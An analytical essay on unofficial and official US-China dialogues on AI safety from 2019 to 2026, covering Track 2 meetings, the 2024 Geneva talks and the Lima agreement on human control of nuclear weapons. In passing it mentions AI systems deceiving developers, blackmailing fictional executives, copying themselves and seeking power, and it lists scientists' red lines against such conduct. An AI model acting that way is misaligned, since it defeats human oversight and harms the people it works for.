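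The evidence that Kissinger warned Xi about AI is thin. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's official readout, *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), covers the history of the relationship and the one-China principle but does not mention AI. Newser's *Kissinger Gets a Warm Welcome From Xi Jinping*, a summary of other outlets' reports, cites officials who said Kissinger discussed AI and the war in Ukraine during the visit. It doesn't specify whether he raised AI with Xi or with one of the ministers he also met. Readouts leave out a great deal, so this omission does not disprove The Economist's account.

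That account is plausible, because Kissinger had been raising the subject in Beijing for years. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu Ying recalls that Kissinger asked to join a session on AI at a Beijing conference in November 2019. Fu, a former vice foreign minister who founded Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, sat on the panel with him and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

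Three months after seeing Xi, Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), which asked Xi and President Joe Biden to talk privately about AI when both were in San Francisco that November. Each leader would explain how he saw the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. They would then set up an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists, whom neither government would formally endorse. The essay also mentions Kissinger and Allison's discussions with "key scientists in both governments", so some contact had probably begun already.

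Kissinger died that November. The Kissinger Dialogues that The Economist reported look like an attempt to create something like the advisory group, although the magazine did not make that connection or report any joint text. These talks are separate from an older series on general US-China relations, which Kissinger chaired with the former state councillor Tang Jiaxuan, according to the state magazine Beijing Review (2023). Without names, dates or a document, outsiders can't tell how often the AI group met or whether it achieved anything beyond introductions.

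### AI companies in Geneva

Somewhat more is known about two meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly in the Middle East and North Africa, convened them. Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, and most other accounts repeat its report, sometimes inaccurately. For example, Ben's Bites' *Secret talks among US companies and Chinese experts on AI safety* dates the meetings to 2022.

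The participants discussed misinformation, threats to social cohesion and the need to spend more on safety research, according to Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024). Salman Shaikh, who runs the mediation group, told the Financial Times that he mainly wanted to draw attention to the risks and opportunities of AI models used worldwide. The group planned further meetings on technical ways to keep AI systems in line with the laws and cultural standards of "each society", according to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024). This was a shrewd choice of topic, because engineers can work together on making a model follow rules without agreeing on whether those rules should include Chinese censorship.

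Accounts differ on what the governments did. Firstpost says the White House and British and Chinese officials gave the meetings their "support". Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* says the organisers briefed those officials beforehand, and The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* says only that the three governments knew in advance. All three summarise the same newspaper report, which relied on one unnamed participant for this point, so it is safest to assume that the governments were informed and did not object.

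ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's biggest AI developers, did not take part in the talks, and Google DeepMind was briefed but did not attend. One participant therefore overstated the group's reach in telling the Financial Times that nobody could set international standards for AI safety unless this group agreed. The Americans could speak from experience about how their companies trained and tested models, while the Chinese scholars could report back to officials but had no say over what Chinese companies released.

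The meetings produced no known joint statement. Firstpost reports that they contributed to the UN Security Council's discussion of AI in July 2023 and to Britain's AI safety summit that November. The Asia Business Daily instead reports that participants discussed proposals from those two events in more detail. Neither outlet names a proposal. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment.

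### Brookings and Tsinghua

The best-documented series is the dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, a think-tank in Washington, and the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying founded. Members of both teams described it in a public Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (January 2025). Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, recalled that Brookings proposed the dialogue after a conference at Tsinghua in July 2019. The first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series at Brookings, had worried that each country would build up military AI without understanding what the other intended.

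By the time of the webinar, the teams had met 11 times, in third countries, or online during the pandemic. The Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest, pays for the meetings. Colin Kahl, who ran the Pentagon's policy office under Biden, leads the American team. For the first few years the participants agreed to publish nothing.

The group spent most of its time on weapons and escalation, and much less on AI that improves itself. According to Fu Ying, they wanted to build the laws of war into AI weapons and to prohibit attacks with such weapons on nuclear power plants and large dams. In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole considers the memos among the group's most useful work. If generals in one country believe that the other country doesn't understand the dangers, they have a reason to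 skip safety work and field their systems sooner. The memos made that belief harder to defend, at least for anyone who read them.

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution designed scenarios in which an AI system causes an accident during a crisis and either country could be responsible. The Chinese team also wrote some of the scenarios, and she found that each side's choices revealed what it feared. Participants later played full war games in teams that mixed Chinese and Americans. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist from Shanghai, said that nobody in the games wanted to lose control of events, because nobody knew how an AI system would reason. Almost everyone kept insisting on a human in the loop.

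The teams also compiled a glossary of AI terms and published it in August 2024. Given the trouble that *anquan* causes, this may have been some of their most practical work. Dong Ting of the Tsinghua centre said that when they discussed a phrase such as "meaningful human control", finding out why the two sides understood it differently mattered more than agreeing on a definition.

The webinar also offers some direct evidence of disagreement among Chinese experts. Ryan Hass of Brookings remarked that the Chinese team seemed more sceptical about AGI, and three of its members responded. Lu did not believe that current methods would lead to AGI. Dong said that many Chinese experts expected breakthroughs within about five years but doubted that large language models were the only route. Xiao said that Chinese scientists were having "a very fierce debate" about whether AGI was near. These disagreements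 were about timing and technology, however. Lu, the most sceptical of the three, was also emphatic about keeping AI under human control, so he was evidently not an accelerationist.

The series was still going in mid-2026, when Xiao and the American participant David Edelman presented its work at a UN conference in Geneva. In a conversation with Hass afterwards, published as Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman said that both countries now worried about terrorists or criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He was also struck to hear Beijing make the familiar American complaint that the technology was moving faster than government could.

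### The military talks in Thailand

A separate group met in Thailand in May 2024, at about the time of the first official talks in Geneva. *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, an article on the American news site DefenseScoop, made the meeting public. It draws on interviews with Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who asked not to be named. The article doesn't identify the convener or any Chinese participant, but it reports that AI joined the agenda of an existing series in about 2018, which suggests that this was not the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue.

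In one exercise, an algorithm malfunctions and a weapon belonging to one invented country kills a pilot from another. The first country then has to persuade the second that it did not mean to attack. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe the first country unless it had already done extensive work on safety standards and on being open about how it prepared its weapons. The unnamed American official thought this had convinced the Chinese side, which preferred to discuss broad principles, that it needed to discuss details too. No Chinese participant has publicly confirmed this.

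The group had earlier worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. In Thailand the Americans hoped to finish proposed standards for testing military AI, including how to investigate an accident. Because neither country would let the other's investigators examine its weapons, the group was looking for a way to assure a rival that a country's own investigators had found the cause of an accident, and that the weapon would stay out of service until engineers had fixed it. The group planned to discuss AI and chemical and biological weapons next.

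In a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that a 75 percent safety level would be enough. When the Americans objected, he asked whether that would mean one dead American. He may have been joking. If he was still in government, the session was technically Track 1.5.

### Scientists and red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety deal most directly with loss of control. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the British-born Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin brought together Chinese and Western scientists for the first meeting in October 2023, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. Unlike the Kissinger Dialogues, these meetings end with a published statement that lists its signatories.

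The Asia Business Daily describes a statement that Yao and other Chinese and Western scientists signed around this time. They warned of an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades and asked for international regulators, compulsory registration of advanced AI systems, and 30 percent of research budgets for safety. The newspaper doesn't name the Dialogues, but the demands closely match those in the Ditchley text.

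The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the best-known result. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped to host it. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such meetings, describe the academy as a quasi-government body that also builds advanced models itself. The participants agreed on five red lines. No AI system, they wrote, should:

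1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
2. take action to increase its own power and influence unduly;
3. substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to break the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
4. carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm; or
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

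The list is more precise than anything in the party's texts, but it has large gaps. The ban on self-improvement exempts improvement that humans approve and assist, so Z.AI's plan to build AI that improves itself could comply if its engineers approved the work. The statement leaves open the important question of whether humans can approve a project once or must approve every step.

The scientists have since tried to work out how to enforce such lines. After meeting in Venice in September 2024, they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and developers to show that their systems would not cross the lines. They also called for research on how to verify such claims across borders. In Shanghai in July 2025, they cited new evidence that AI systems could deceive their developers, and again asked for red lines that other countries could verify. No government has adopted the five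 lines as binding rules.

### The claim of influence

Brookings makes the most specific claim that private talks changed official policy. Kahl said in the webinar that the participants had found they agreed that humans should control decisions to launch nuclear weapons. He was proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed the same principle in November 2024. He claimed only that the private agreement came first, but Forrest went further and attributed the progress to the glossary.

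The claim is hard to sustain on the American side. The United States, Britain and France all publicly committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2022. Kahl was running the Pentagon's policy office at the time, so he may have brought the principle from government to the dialogue rather than the other way round. China, by contrast, had changed its public position by 2024. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, former national security adviser Jake Sullivan (2026) says that this change was not trivial and that Beijing's agreement was not easy to get.

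The participants have published no evidence that the idea reached the Chinese government from the Tsinghua team, which would be needed to show that the dialogue helped. A dated memo from Tsinghua to the foreign ministry would be good evidence, as would a Chinese official's recollection of where the proposal came from. Evidence that Beijing had resisted the principle until a particular round of the dialogue and accepted it soon afterwards would also help. The glossary came out only three months before the presidents' statement, so it is unlikely to have been a cause unless officials had seen drafts.

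A participant in the Thailand talks made a similar claim about an earlier summit, telling DefenseScoop that without Track 2 dialogues, AI would probably not have been among the results of Biden's meeting with Xi in November 2023. Officials, this person said, had to feel comfortable with such a complicated subject before they recommended it to their leaders. On the American side, at least, it is clear how the talks reach officials. The American team met Pentagon officials before going to Thailand and planned to see them again afterwards, and former officials also debrief old colleagues "over a beer". The participant could only hope that the Chinese did the same. But the two presidents had other reasons to discuss AI that month. ChatGPT had been out for a year, and Britain had just invited China to an AI summit.

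China's AI Safety Governance Framework may also show the Dialogues' influence. It came out six months after the Beijing meeting, and its warnings about AI that copies itself and seeks power resemble the first two red lines. Several signatories also had access to officials. But researchers had been writing about the same dangers in English for years, so the warnings could have come from that work rather than the Dialogues.

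The private talks did not, however, give the two governments a shared agenda. By May 2024 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for more than four years, yet Hass calls that month's official talks "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, recalled in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side had sought geopolitical advantage.

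Edelman's claim for Track 2 is more modest. He says that officials have no time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies, and that outsiders can explore ideas for them while their governments keep "total deniability". This is a sensible defence, but an official who credits a private dialogue for an idea gives up that deniability, so even influential talks would leave little public evidence of their influence.

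### Objections and the organisers' replies

Critics worry that China uses such meetings to gather intelligence. The unnamed American in the Thailand talks assumes that it does, but would like Beijing to learn how Americans test weapons for safety. This person thinks the information will arrive faster if someone "whose job it is to collect information on us" sends in a report. That reasoning applies to safety methods, which both countries gain from sharing, but not to knowledge that would help a rival build more powerful AI. To protect that knowledge, Guest and colleagues recommend rules against sharing technical details, and participants who can be trusted to follow them.

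Some Chinese have the same fear about Americans. *MAD problem*, an article on the prospects for cooperation, reports a suspicion that sharing safety data is a ruse to get at China's technology. It also quotes Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, who says Chinese strategists are generally wary of agreements with a technologically stronger country. American advocates of talks can add to this distrust. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July 2026 former US officials recommended official AI talks partly because Washington would learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

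The participants may also have motives other than safety. Chinese scholars have reason to argue that cooperation requires looser export controls, and American technology companies may profit from selling to China. Some unofficial talks deal with chips openly. Semiconductors were on the agenda when former officials and experts from universities, think-tanks and industry met in Beijing in October 2025 for the eighth round of another series, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

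A critic could cite Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. He supported the chip controls in January 2023, but after a book tour of China in 2026 he argued that they had failed and that loosening them might be worth it in exchange for a safety agreement. Mallaby told The Wire China that he would not give up the controls unilaterally, and that China was only about six months behind despite them. His argument should be judged on whether that estimate is right, not on whom he met, but it does show how quickly a conversation about safety can turn to chips.

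Guest and colleagues don't address chips directly, but they suggest non-partisan funding and a focus on technical questions. They also recommend avoiding discussion of military uses of AI, because people tend to think about national security in terms of winners and losers. The Brookings and Thailand groups did discuss military uses and still lasted for years, possibly because they concentrated on accidents, which neither army wants.

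Self-selection is a more serious problem. Foreigners already hear from a skewed sample of China's elite, and organisers skew it further by choosing people who will be constructive, as Guest and colleagues recommend. The people who assess the talks are often involved in them too. Scott Singer, whose work with Matt Sheehan is among the best on Chinese AI policy, convenes Track 2 dialogues, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

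The organisers' best answer is that they don't claim to have a representative sample. Xiao said scholars should do the research while their governments are not ready to discuss the subject directly. Guest and colleagues want participants to understand how little influence their counterparts may have, so that nobody feels betrayed when a government or company does the opposite of what a professor from its country said. They also expect Chinese participants to be closer to their government than the Americans are to theirs. This makes officials in Beijing more likely to hear what happened at the meetings, but limits what the Chinese participants can say.

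Mallaby had about thirty conversations about AI in eight days, at research institutes and at companies including Huawei, and was surprised that people brought up safety without being asked. He had not chosen them for their interest in safety, so this is somewhat better evidence of wider concern than a safety conference would provide. But when he mentioned it to his book's translator, the man told him not to kid himself. Members of the elite were discussing safety, the translator said, but there was not much willingness in the Communist Party to do anything except accelerate.

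## The first official talks, 2023 to 2024

By the autumn of 2023, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for four years, and staff from American AI companies had met Chinese scholars twice in Geneva. These talks were unofficial, and nobody in them could commit a government to anything. The two governments had not yet held official talks on AI. On 15 November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Filoli, a country house in Woodside, California, and agreed to start them.

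### One sentence at Woodside

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) gave AI a single sentence, among much longer passages on drugs, military communications, Taiwan and Ukraine. In that sentence, the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported only an agreement to hold talks on AI and did not mention advanced systems or safety. The Carnegie Endowment called the result modest and found the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one.

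This difference may help explain what went wrong later. American officials could treat the Woodside summit as an agreement to discuss the dangers of the most capable models, while Chinese officials had publicly agreed only to discuss AI. The United States had also tightened its chip controls a month before the summit, which gave China a grievance to raise.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that in private Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced that AI required some cooperation. But "their level of urgency was considerably lower than ours", he said, and they expected a long process.

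Sullivan dealt with both men directly, so his account is better evidence than most of what outsiders have about Xi's view of AI. But it is still one negotiator's impression of another. Xi had an incentive to seem reasonable at a summit meant to calm relations, and he gave up little by agreeing to talk.

### Who went to Geneva

The delegations met six months later, on 14 May 2024, behind closed doors. According to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), American officials had told reporters that they wanted to exchange views on technical risks, especially those of advanced systems, and did not expect particular results. Han (2024) reported in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* that the two sides would also discuss how each defined "risk" and "safety", a sensible place to start because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

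China announced a broader agenda. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", and said both governments had agreed to the agenda. The last item let each side raise its own complaints, so the Americans had some warning that China would bring up chips.

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American team. Chhabra ran technology and national security at the White House's National Security Council, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought staff from both institutions and from the Commerce Department, which ran the new American AI safety institute but also wrote and enforced the export controls.

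Yang Tao led the Chinese delegation. He headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese readout. The science ministry, the planning commission, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the office of the party's foreign affairs commission also sent representatives. Neither government listed anyone from its armed forces, so the delegates would have struggled to settle anything about military AI.

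The foreign ministry's arms control department handles international negotiations on AI governance, but Beijing put Yang's department in charge instead. Geopolitechs concluded from this that China saw the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with America, much like earlier talks on climate change, and that AI safety came second. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

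This contrast is probably a little overstated. Chhabra and Center were national security officials too, and four of the Chinese agencies write most of China's AI policy. But the readouts list agencies and name almost nobody beyond the chairs, so outsiders can't tell whether the internet regulator sent someone who tests models or someone who receives foreign visitors. The chairs matter most in any case, because they decide what the delegation says first and what it keeps returning to.

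China had experts who could have discussed loss of control in detail. Two months earlier, Chinese and Western scientists had agreed in Beijing on red lines for AI. If the leadership had considered the danger pressing, it would presumably have wanted some of these experts at the front of its delegation. Leaving diplomats in charge fits Sullivan's impression that Xi was in no hurry.

### Three records of one day

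Each government published its summary the day after the meeting. Two years later, four people who had attended gave a third account to the Los Angeles Times.

| | US statement | Chinese statement | Attendees' account in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" | High American hopes, quickly disappointed |
| AI risk | The two sides compared approaches to safety and risk management | The two sides discussed risks, governance and economic development | The Chinese side treated runaway AI as academic |
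| Complaints | Misuse of AI, including by China | US restrictions on Chinese AI | The Chinese side soon turned to export controls |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco | – |

The accounts agree that the meeting produced no deal and that China objected to American restrictions. The American summary mentioned China's misuse of AI but not chips, and the Chinese summary mentioned the restrictions but not misuse. Based on the two summaries, Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* described AI as another flashpoint between the two countries.

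Neither government mentioned runaway AI, so the official record doesn't support the attendees' claim that one side told the other its worries were theoretical. The record doesn't contradict the claim either, because "exchange perspectives" could describe such a conversation.

Washington's statement suited an administration six months from an election. Geopolitechs thought that "misuse" in it probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses, and that American officials needed to be seen raising them. The Chinese statement presented China as a responsible power that wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance while America held China back. In the government's English version, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), China complained of "restrictions and repression". State media made the same case to foreign readers, and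 experts quoted in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) blamed American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation.

The attendees' interests are harder to judge because the newspaper does not say which side they were on. They were probably American, since every source the article names is American and it presents the talks as a story of American hopes and Chinese obstruction. Officials whose meeting achieved little have a reason to blame the other side. In 2026, one named participant, Daniel Remler, who had led AI policy at the State Department, also wanted the Trump administration to enter any new talks with "clear-eyed expectations".

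The account is still believable on the main point. China's statement confirms the complaint about restrictions, and Center has separately recalled that the Chinese side sought geopolitical advantage. His recollection may not be independent, since he could be one of the newspaper's four sources.

The attendees' account leaves out the American complaint about China's misuse of AI. That complaint fit poorly with the talks if their purpose was to discuss the technical dangers of advanced models. Human rights may well have belonged in the meeting, but because the Americans raised them, it is harder to say that one side came to discuss safety and the other came to discuss politics.

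Sullivan judges the meeting less harshly in his own article. He concedes that it had no significant results but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk for further work. He doesn't name the areas. He argues in the article for more talks with China, so he had reason to find some value in the first round, just as Remler had reason to stress its failure.

### The missing Chinese account

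No Chinese delegate appears to have given a public account of the meeting. Describing a closed negotiation to a foreign newspaper would be much riskier for a Chinese official than for a retired American one.

The nearest substitute is the Geopolitechs commentary, published soon after the meeting. It was written by a former international lawyer who had joined several expert discussions on AI governance in the preceding months but does not claim to have been in Geneva. The commentary calls the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" and counts it as a success that the two sides sat down calmly.

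American warnings might also have irritated the Chinese side. Most Chinese experts, in the author's experience, cared more about China's right to develop AI. Some believed that China was already ahead on regulation, because its companies had to watermark AI content, use lawful training data and pass safety assessments. Congress had passed no comparable law, and a new president could cancel Biden's executive order on AI. A Chinese official with this view could reasonably wonder why a country with fewer rules was warning China.

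The two sides may also have meant different things by the gravest risks. The commentary defines "existential risks" as the use of AI to control or make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This definition doesn't cover an AI system that escapes its operators. The author thought countries would agree on strict rules if they became convinced that such dangers existed, but that proving this still required "concrete research".

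Calling loss of control theoretical was defensible in May 2024, and a delegate who did so may simply have been describing the evidence at the time. The best-known tests, in which AI models blackmailed fictional executives or passed early-warning levels for copying themselves, came out the following year. Limited evidence would still be a poor reason to change the subject, since governments usually want to discuss a catastrophe before anyone has shown that it could happen.

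### Did the delegates contradict China's scientists?

Andrew Yao called AI a greater existential danger than nuclear or biological weapons two months after the Geneva talks. If the attendees are right, Chinese officials had dismissed a risk that the country's most honoured computer scientist took seriously. This looks like the split that The Economist described, but there are other explanations.

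The simplest explanation is that the delegates were doing their jobs. Yang's department handles relations with America, and the chip controls were the largest irritant in those relations over AI. The internet regulator's later conduct supports this explanation. It had people in Geneva, and four months later a standards committee associated with it published the framework that warned of AI seeking power and copying itself. The specialists behind the framework probably already knew of these risks at the time of the talks. Probably either they did not attend, or the regulator's delegates kept to a position that the diplomats had set.

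Sullivan thinks the Chinese officials meant what they said. He told the Los Angeles Times that they were "not as AGI-pilled" as the Americans, meaning less convinced that human-level AI was near and would change everything. Loss of control therefore seemed abstract to them and not very relevant to how AI was spreading through the Chinese economy.

Remler doubts that China was ever so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of its risks. His evidence is that people in Chinese AI labs follow American work closely, and that many despaired when they saw Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026. But the reactions of engineers two years after Geneva are weak evidence of what a foreign ministry official believed in 2024.

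A negotiator can also gain by hiding concern, because the side that seems to want an agreement less can ask for more. Singer says Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024, in which China would have promised stronger safety measures in exchange for looser export controls. If Beijing hoped for such a deal, it had no reason to admit that it wanted the safety measures anyway. The same newspaper article describes a related worry among Americans that China tends to plead weakness in negotiations and wins concessions, as some in Washington now believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

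People in the room heard what the Chinese delegates said but not why, so their accounts can't settle which explanation is right. The meeting does show that the scientists' warnings had not become China's negotiating position by May 2024. That is evidence against The Economist's judgement, three months later, that the worried side was gaining influence. It isn't decisive, because the party's plenum resolution and the regulator's framework both came after Geneva, and influence at home may take a while to affect diplomacy.

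### Sullivan goes to Beijing

Sullivan visited Beijing from 27 to 29 August 2024, days after The Economist's article appeared. No American national security adviser had visited since 2016. He held long talks with Wang Yi and then met Xi. He also met General Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

After the talks with Wang, China said the two governments would hold a second round of the AI dialogue at a suitable time. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* also lists an earlier headline about an agreement on a second round. That round never took place under Biden. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* had predicted that political and institutional constraints would keep limiting the official dialogue, and that unofficial contacts could do much more.

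The visit mattered mainly because Sullivan met Xi, who chairs the military commission and has authority over nuclear weapons. Yang Tao and the regulators could describe China's AI policy but had no such authority. Sullivan has said that negotiations over a statement on nuclear weapons ran for about a year after Woodside, so they must have been under way in August. But his 2026 article about them does not mention the trip, so crediting it with the result would be a guess. Contacts of this kind are also fragile. Xi has since removed Zhang, whose fall Sullivan discussed in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026).

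### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, at a summit of Pacific economies. Donald Trump had won the American election eleven days earlier. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records their agreement that humans must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) was more explicit, reporting human control "instead of AI".

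The two sides had described the Woodside agreement differently, but this time their summaries matched closely, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording. The rest of the American passage shows signs of compromise. It referred to "AI systems" rather than the "advanced AI systems" of 2023, and it added that the leaders wanted to promote "AI for good for all", which sounds much more like Chinese diplomacy than American. Both leaders also wanted their armed forces to develop AI prudently and responsibly, but they didn't say what that would rule out.

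The commitment on nuclear weapons requires only that a human control the decision to use them. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the two countries had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but this overstates the commitment, because command and control also includes the sensors, communications and analysis that lead up to a decision. Either country could use AI to analyze satellite data and warn its president of incoming missiles. The president would still decide, but perhaps within minutes and with little information besides the AI's warning. The two governments did not define "human control", so they left open whether that would count.

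The Lima statement also addresses a different danger from the runaway AI that the Americans had tried to discuss in Geneva. In it, the leaders said only that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi could agree to this while regarding runaway AI as science fiction, so the statement is weak evidence that Beijing had changed its mind about runaway AI.

### Why this was possible

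Neither side had to give up anything it wanted to promise that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No leader wants to hand that decision to software, especially Xi, who has spent his career making sure that the party controls the army. America had already made the same commitment in 2022, so only China was making a new one. Because the promise didn't involve chips, China could not easily present it as an attempt to slow down its AI industry, and Washington didn't have to offer looser export controls in return.

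The timing probably helped too. Biden used the meeting to stress stability during the handover and to protect the progress he had made with Xi, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*. Xi said he was ready to work with the next administration, and a harmless agreement with the outgoing one was an easy way to show it.

Reaching an agreement still took a long time. Washington was pressing China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons even before the Geneva meeting, according to Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024), and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes months of reported resistance. Sullivan gives two reasons for the delay. Chinese officials are suspicious of any American proposal to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing with Washington would put some distance between Beijing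 and Moscow.

### Cheap and impossible to check

In May 2024, before the leaders met, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, called human control over nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear", as Keaten (2024) reported in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. Scharre was urging the two countries to clear it, but his description explains why the leaders' statement impressed some critics so little. Sullivan largely agrees. He told The Wire China that the statement was "the lowest of low hanging fruit", but pointed out that China had taken a year to agree to it.

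He treats the delay as a sign that Beijing gave something up by agreeing. It may have, if the friction with Russia was real. But a government can also hold back an easy concession in the hope of getting something for it, in which case the delay wouldn't show that Beijing had made a sacrifice.

Verification is the more serious difficulty. An inspector can count missiles, as Sullivan notes, but counting algorithms is much harder, and so is finding out everything an algorithm can do. To check the Lima promise, each country's inspectors would have to examine the software and procedures the other would use to order a nuclear attack, which no nuclear power would allow. Even if one did, its engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. The lack of verification is uncomfortable given the size of the arsenals. America had 3,708 warheads when RSIS (2024), a school of international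 studies in Singapore, discussed the Geneva talks, and China had far fewer but was adding to them quickly.

An unverifiable promise can still have some effect inside the government that makes it. A Chinese officer who wanted to automate a nuclear launch would now have to argue against a position that Xi has taken in public. This benefit is modest, and outsiders could not observe it, but it is probably larger in China than in America, where human control over nuclear launches was already policy.

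Sullivan also presented the statement as a precedent. He told reporters that day that the two countries had never said this together before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He later called it "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI. Its value as a precedent depended on whether others followed it, and Biden had two months left in office.

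Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that during the transition he had advised Trump's incoming team that they "should really pick up that dialogue". A second round had been promised but not scheduled. He said the new administration took a far more laissez-faire view of AI and did not seem particularly interested.

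## The freeze and the quiet revival, January 2025 to August 2026

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said the Chinese model proved Trump was right to revoke the order, because Biden had restricted American companies without asking whether China would restrict its own. For more than a year, the administration did not act on Sullivan's advice to keep talking to Beijing about AI risk.

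### Why the talks stopped

The talks froze mainly because the new administration did not want them. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials "openly mocked" AI safety. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. An official who believed that had little reason to hold talks about runaway AI. Gewirtz served under Biden and may be ungenerous to the Trump administration, but Krishnan's remark supports his account.

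The administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think-tank, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but the problem is real, because a Chinese adviser who recommends caution has to explain why China should be careful while its rival says it intends to dominate.

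Disputes over chips also displaced discussion of AI safety. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, when American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during most of 2025, they talked mainly about export controls and computing power. But these disputes can't explain the freeze by themselves, because the two governments were also arguing over chips in 2024 and still met in Geneva.

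There is little sign that Beijing pressed for talks either. Gewirtz says Chinese officials at first gave the Biden team a "cold shoulder" on AI safety, then agreed to discuss it once they saw little downside. In September 2025, Matt Sheehan asked people involved in China's AI Safety Governance Framework what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant. They told him the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it. A government still working out its own view was unlikely to press a reluctant United States for talks.

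Chinese scholars were more eager. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for the official dialogue to resume, and in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Chinese interest in talks therefore predates Anthropic's announcement of Mythos.

### Whether AI risk came up in 2025

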